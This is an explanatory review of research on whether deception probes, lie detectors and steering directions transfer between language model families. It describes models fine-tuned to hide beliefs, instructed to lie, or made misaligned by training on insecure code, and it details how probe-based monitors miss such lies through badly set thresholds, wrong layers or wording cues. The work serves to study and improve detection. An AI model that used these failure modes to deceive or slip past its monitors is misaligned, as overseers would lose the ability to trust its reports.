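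This comparison doesn't support a conclusion about grouped-query attention, because three of the four models in the first group seem to be misclassified. Both Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, and all the heads in the original Gemma 2B share one set of keys and values. That leaves SmolLM2, at 47%, as the only model with ordinary attention. The models with shared keys and values range from 20% to 63%. Each figure also comes from only 30 problems and the single most influential head, and the models differ in training and size. A fair test would be to train two versions of one model on the same data, changing only whether the heads share keys and values.

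## Do safety findings in one model family hold in another?

Researchers who study deception in one model family may want to reuse their work in another. They can train a new probe on the new model by the same method, carry over the finished probe, or assume that their conclusion still holds, for example that a Qwen model shows no sign of deception because a similar Llama model showed none. Methods can usually run on a new family, but the results vary widely. A finished probe can also work if researchers have suitable data for translating between the two models' activations. A conclusion that something is absent transfers least reliably.

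### Carrying a finished probe to another model

A probe trained on one language model can't read another directly, because the two models' vectors differ in length and use different directions for the same concept. A researcher can get around this by running both models on the same prompts and fitting a map from the source model's vectors to the target's. A linear map has the form

ŷ = xW + b,

where x is the source's vector for a prompt, ŷ is the predicted vector in the target, and fitting determines W and b. The prompts need no labels.

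*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether findings transfer between 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as the source for each of the others, giving 110 ordered pairs. Two of the tools only read activations. The correctness direction is the average difference between the activation vectors for right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions, and the tool picks the answer whose vector lies furthest along it. The sentiment probe is the difference between the average vectors for 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

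To score a carried correctness direction, the researchers computed its recovery,

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0),

where E_native is the accuracy with the target's own direction, E_carried is the accuracy with the carried one, and E_0 is the accuracy when the model simply picks the answer it finds most probable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 34% to 78% with its own direction. A carried direction that reached 67% would have a recovery of 33/44, or 75%.

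The table gives average results for different maps. ARC is a set of science exam questions. For sentiment, the table gives plain accuracy, and the targets' own probes averaged 89.5%.

| Data used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
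| Maths word problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, general map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The task prompts were examples of what the tool reads, such as questions paired with right and wrong answers, with no labels showing which were right. Adding these prompts to the map's data made the transferred tools nearly as good as the target models' own. Random directions failed, whether the researchers drew them in the target or transferred them through the map, so the success depended on the particular direction. (Recovery is negative when a tool picks worse answers than the model does unaided.) A direction linked to refusal also transferred, and this depended on the map's data in a similar way.

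Once the map had task prompts, it hardly mattered whether two models came from the same family. Recovery on ARC averaged 85% within families and 88% across them. Model size mattered more for this tool. The two smallest source models were much less reliable than the rest.

Transferring a tool from another model is most useful when labels for the target model are scarce. On ARC, a direction transferred using 200 unlabelled questions worked about as well as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. A researcher who can label 50 questions would do better to refit the direction in the target. For sentiment, a probe transferred using ten unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built from ten labelled reviews.

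All 11 models are decoder-only transformers, so the study shows transfer between families, not between architectures. The study didn't test whether a probe transfers to a state-space model or a mixture of experts. A researcher could fit the same kind of map to Mamba's residual stream, but the map would leave out whatever Mamba keeps in its recurrent state. The study also didn't test a deception probe, sparse autoencoder features or circuits.

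### The coverage score

The general questions included 600 from ARC, yet the map fitted on them recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a proposed answer, but the general data contained only questions, so it included little of the variation that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a number. Suppose the map's training data vary by an amount s_i along axis i, and the tool has a component a_i along that axis. Their fitting method, ridge regression, penalizes large weights by an amount λ, and as a result it keeps only a fraction s_i/(s_i + λ) of what lies along each axis. The coverage score is the length of what remains divided by the original length:

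c = √( Σ a_i² [s_i/(s_i + λ)]² ) / √( Σ a_i² ).

For example, a tool might have components 0.6 and 0.8, with λ set to 1. If the data vary by 99 along the first axis and not at all along the second, the map reduces the components to 0.594 and 0, so c is 0.59. If new prompts add a variation of 9 along the second axis, the reduced components are 0.594 and 0.72, and c rises to 0.93.

They prove that if the two models really do correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

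sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the best case, κ = 1, the angle in the example could be as large as 54 degrees before the new prompts and at most 21 degrees after them.

Across all pairs, maps and repetitions, the rank correlation between coverage and performance was 0.71 on ARC, 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. But for any one map, coverage was usually a poor predictor of which pairs of models would do well, because κ varies between pairs and coverage doesn't measure it. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool will work on a particular new model.

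Coverage also requires knowing which inputs the tool operates on, which is easy when they are film reviews. For deception, a researcher would need prompts on which the new model's activations vary between honesty and deception, and finding them requires already having some idea of when the model deceives.

### Why earlier maps failed

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, reported that maps between models fail when the subject changes. They fitted maps for 20 pairs of models and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average vector, and negative for worse ones. On new questions of the same kind, R² was about 0.5 for TruthfulQA and 0.4 for arithmetic problems. When they applied the TruthfulQA maps to arithmetic, R² averaged −3.83. They concluded that the two kinds of reasoning occupy separate,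 perpendicular parts of the activation space.

The later study by Armstrong and colleagues reproduced the failure and gave a simpler explanation, that the maps were extrapolating beyond their training data. Maps fitted on one of nine subjects had an average R² of 0.48 on that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine reached 0.47, almost as high as the single-subject maps on their own subjects, but a map fitted on eight still failed on the ninth, with an R² of −0.62. This explanation is compatible with the idea that subjects occupy separate parts of the space, since a map fitted on one part would have no data on another. But it means a failed map isn't evidence that two models represent a subject in incompatible ways.

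Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, reported a different kind of failure. Syed fine-tuned four small models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral lines, on insecure code. This training can make a model misbehave on unrelated requests, and the study measured one symptom, code appearing in answers to 115 questions unrelated to programming. Subtracting a direction found within each model reduced the number of answers containing code by 21 to 51. In three of the four models, random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

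Directions mapped from another family also reduced the symptom in six of the twelve pairs, by 13 to 46 answers. But random directions, or directions at right angles to the mapped one, reduced it about as much. Syed suggests that the target models were sensitive to any disturbance in that region of their activations, and that the effect didn't depend on a shared representation of misalignment. The mapped directions may also have been longer than those in the within-model tests, where random directions did little, because Syed matched each control to the length of the direction it was testing. The maps came from only 115 prompts, which may have left the relevant direction poorly covered.

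Other evidence on steering is weak. Agarwal (2026) transferred steering directions between five models, in 20 ordered pairs. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that the transferred directions succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% at baseline. The advantage of the transferred directions was not statistically significant.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

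The case for reusing tools rests partly on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models trained on different data and for different purposes converge towards a shared representation because they all model the same world. If so, a direction that represents "true" in one model should have a counterpart in any other capable model, and a few unlabelled prompts should be enough to find it.

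Some evidence supports this. Armstrong and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoder features recurred across language models, as they did in the earlier comparison of Mamba and Pythia. Armstrong and colleagues also compared 17 models without fitting any map, using a 0-to-1 similarity measure like the one in Usama and Chang's study. Halfway through the networks, the similarity averaged 0.84, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the prompts.

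A stricter measure showed less agreement between models. It compared lists of the ten prompts whose vectors were most similar to a given prompt's in each model, and two models' lists had only 37% of their entries in common on average. The models agreed more on the broad arrangement than on the details. As Usama and Chang had found, agreement was higher within families than across them and generally lower in late layers. As in their study, the shared transformer design may account for some of the agreement.

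A fitted map can also reveal agreement that a direct comparison misses. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) found that, in all five model families it tested, agreement between representations grew faster with model size when measured with a linear map than without one. Larger models have longer vectors, which give the map more numbers to use, but the result held when the researchers reduced every vector to 256 numbers. As models grow, one model's representation can therefore be recovered more accurately from another's, but a probe may still not work on a new model without translation.

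The opposing view is that researchers must check each model anew, because a shared arrangement of ordinary prompts is weak evidence about rare or hidden behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues take a position between the two, describing convergence as agreement within the regions covered by the data used to fit the map between models. Researchers can easily supply such data for sentiment and exam questions. The evidence on deception is less encouraging, even when researchers refit the probe on every model.

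### Refitting deception probes on other families

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the broadest study. It evaluated four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One detector was a language model that read the full transcript, including the reasoning. The researchers trained the other three, including two activation probes, separately for each model. In the main test, system prompts told the models to lie or be honest about trivia, and the researchers kept only questions that each model answered correctly under neutral instructions.

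All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This fits *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which found consistent directions for truth only in more capable models. A probing method may therefore fail on a new model family because the models are less capable, regardless of their architecture.

The probes did much worse on lies that came from training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The median for one established type of probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. For a new probe that reads the model's answer to "did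 you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The transcript reader scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. The probes' drop in accuracy occurred within one family and is larger than many of the differences reported between families.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used the same method on four model families. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, and took the difference between its average activations in the two roles as a deception direction. They compared this with an ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions. The table shows the share of lies caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of honest answers. Guessing again gives an AUROC of 0.5.

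| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies caught, role-play direction | 47% | 2% | 14% | 43% |
| Lies caught, ordinary probe | 32% | 2% | 13% | 28% |
| AUROC on instructed lies, role-play direction | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The first two rows average over different sets of lies for different models, so they exaggerate or hide some of the differences. The last row uses the one kind of lie that the researchers tested on all four models, and Qwen is still far behind.

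Qwen often failed to stay in character, which seemed a likely cause of the direction's poor performance. When Al Zami and colleagues changed the prompts, the share of fully convincing role-play rose from 28% to 69%, but the direction still did poorly. Depth may be a better explanation. They had chosen the middle layer in advance, and on Qwen the direction stayed near chance until about 71% of the way through the network. At one later layer, it reached an average AUROC of 0.85 across datasets. They picked that layer after seeing the results, so the figure is probably too high, but it suggests that Qwen's activations contained a signal that a probe at the middle layer missed.

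The role-play direction's success on Llama is also partly misleading, because on one set of lies it mostly detected the wording of denials. Most lies in this set are denials, in which the model claims not to know an answer that it has been shown to know. The direction had an AUROC of 0.91 on the full set. When the researchers kept only lies and honest answers with exactly the same wording, the AUROC fell to 0.72, within the range that random directions reached.

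A different direction, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, separated the identically worded replies better than random directions did on Llama and Mistral, but only slightly better on Qwen. It did not beat random directions on Gemma, though that test had only 34 lies. Even a carefully controlled result in one model family may therefore not hold in another.

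*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found similar reversals. An existing lie probe that was stable on Llama scored only 0.74 on Gemma 3 and 0.67 on Gemma 4. Another scored 1.00 on Gemma 4 when the model wrote its own replies, but 0.17 when the researchers supplied replies under a shared persona. The paper's own probe never fell below 0.90 on any of the three models, so a probing method can be stable across families, at least in the conditions its designers tested.

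*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a small study, tested whether a deception probe transfers between model families without refitting. It described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which made three models with different vectors comparable. A probe trained on one model detected lies that another had been instructed to tell, with an average AUROC of 0.93. But the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, but for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, meaning the probe ranked honest answers above lies. The padding affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so it is unclear whether the original result depended on length or the padding itself disrupted the probe.

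Researchers also need to hold the probe's training prompts fixed when they compare families. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the choice of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes also fail to generalize across some layers, instructions and levels of difficulty. If two studies of different families use different prompts or layers, their results may differ for that reason alone.

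### When a threshold moves to another model

Someone has to choose the probe score that triggers an alarm, and small mistakes in this choice can have large effects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

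Moving to another model can shift the scores themselves. Suppose that on one family, honest replies have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores for lies follow the same curve with mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest replies and 75% of lies. If all scores shift by an amount d on a new family and the threshold stays where it was,

false alarms = 1 − Φ(2.33 − d), and lies caught = 1 − Φ(−0.67 − d),

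where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

| Scores on the new family | False alarms | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 75% |
| All scores fall by one standard deviation | 0.04% | 37% |
| All scores rise by one standard deviation | 9% | 95% |
| Only the scores for lies fall by one standard deviation | 1% | 37% |

In each of the first three rows, the probe separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.98, so a paper that reported only AUROC would show perfect transfer. But a monitor that kept the old threshold would miss most lies or flag nine times as many honest replies.

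The researcher can correct a uniform shift by resetting the threshold using honest replies from the new model, without any examples of lies. This takes many honest replies, because with only 100, a 1% threshold depends on the one or two highest scores. Resetting the threshold wouldn't help in the last row, where the lies' scores have moved closer to those of the honest replies. Honest replies alone can't reveal this problem, because their scores haven't changed.

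In practice, probes miss lies both because the threshold is badly placed and because their scores separate lies from truthful answers poorly. In the study by Al Zami and colleagues, the ordinary probe separated the two well on Llama's false denials of knowledge, with an AUROC of 0.94, yet it detected none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. But across all the Llama datasets, choosing a separate threshold for each raised the probe's average balanced accuracy only from 0.63 to 0.65, so most of the missed lies were due to poor separation.

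### Why a null result transfers worst

A researcher can check a probe's flags on a new model by reading the replies and judging whether they are lies, but can't check a lack of flags this way. If the probe flags nothing, the model may be honest, or the probe may be at the wrong layer, have the wrong threshold or respond to wording that the model doesn't use. The value of a null result depends on how often the probe would catch a lie in the new model, and results from another family are a poor guide to that.

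Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a reply is a lie. If the probe catches 75% of lies with 1% false alarms, its silence lowers that chance to

0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 2.7%.

If the scores have fallen by one standard deviation, the probe catches only 37%, and a negative result lowers the chance from 10% to 6.5%. With the 2% detection rate on Qwen, a negative result lowers it only to 9.9%. The researcher can't tell from a negative result which of the three cases applies.

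Even with a perfect probe, a safety finding about one model couldn't be assumed to hold for another. Whether a model deceives depends on its training, and two models with the same architecture can behave very differently. In the study by Syed, the Qwen model put code into 4 of 115 unrelated answers before fine-tuning and 76 afterwards, so a finding of no problem in the original model would have been wrong for its fine-tuned copy.

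Researchers should test the probe on known lies from the new model before taking a lack of detections as evidence that the model is honest. They can prompt the model to lie, try several layers and reset the threshold, and they should also check whether one direction is enough. *Caught in the Act* (2025), which trained deception probes on six models, repeatedly removed directions to estimate how many carry information about deception.

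But the drop on trained lies shows that a probe that catches prompted lies may still miss the lies that matter most. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model trained to deny something may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the denial or may repeat it without holding a conflicting belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models built to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied, so a probe that doesn't flag such a model may be correct.

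Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they can already detect in some way. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can help as one part of an audit but can't support a claim such as "this model does not have this goal" with 95% confidence. That limit applies to models that researchers have tested directly, and the claim is weaker still for an untested model in another family.
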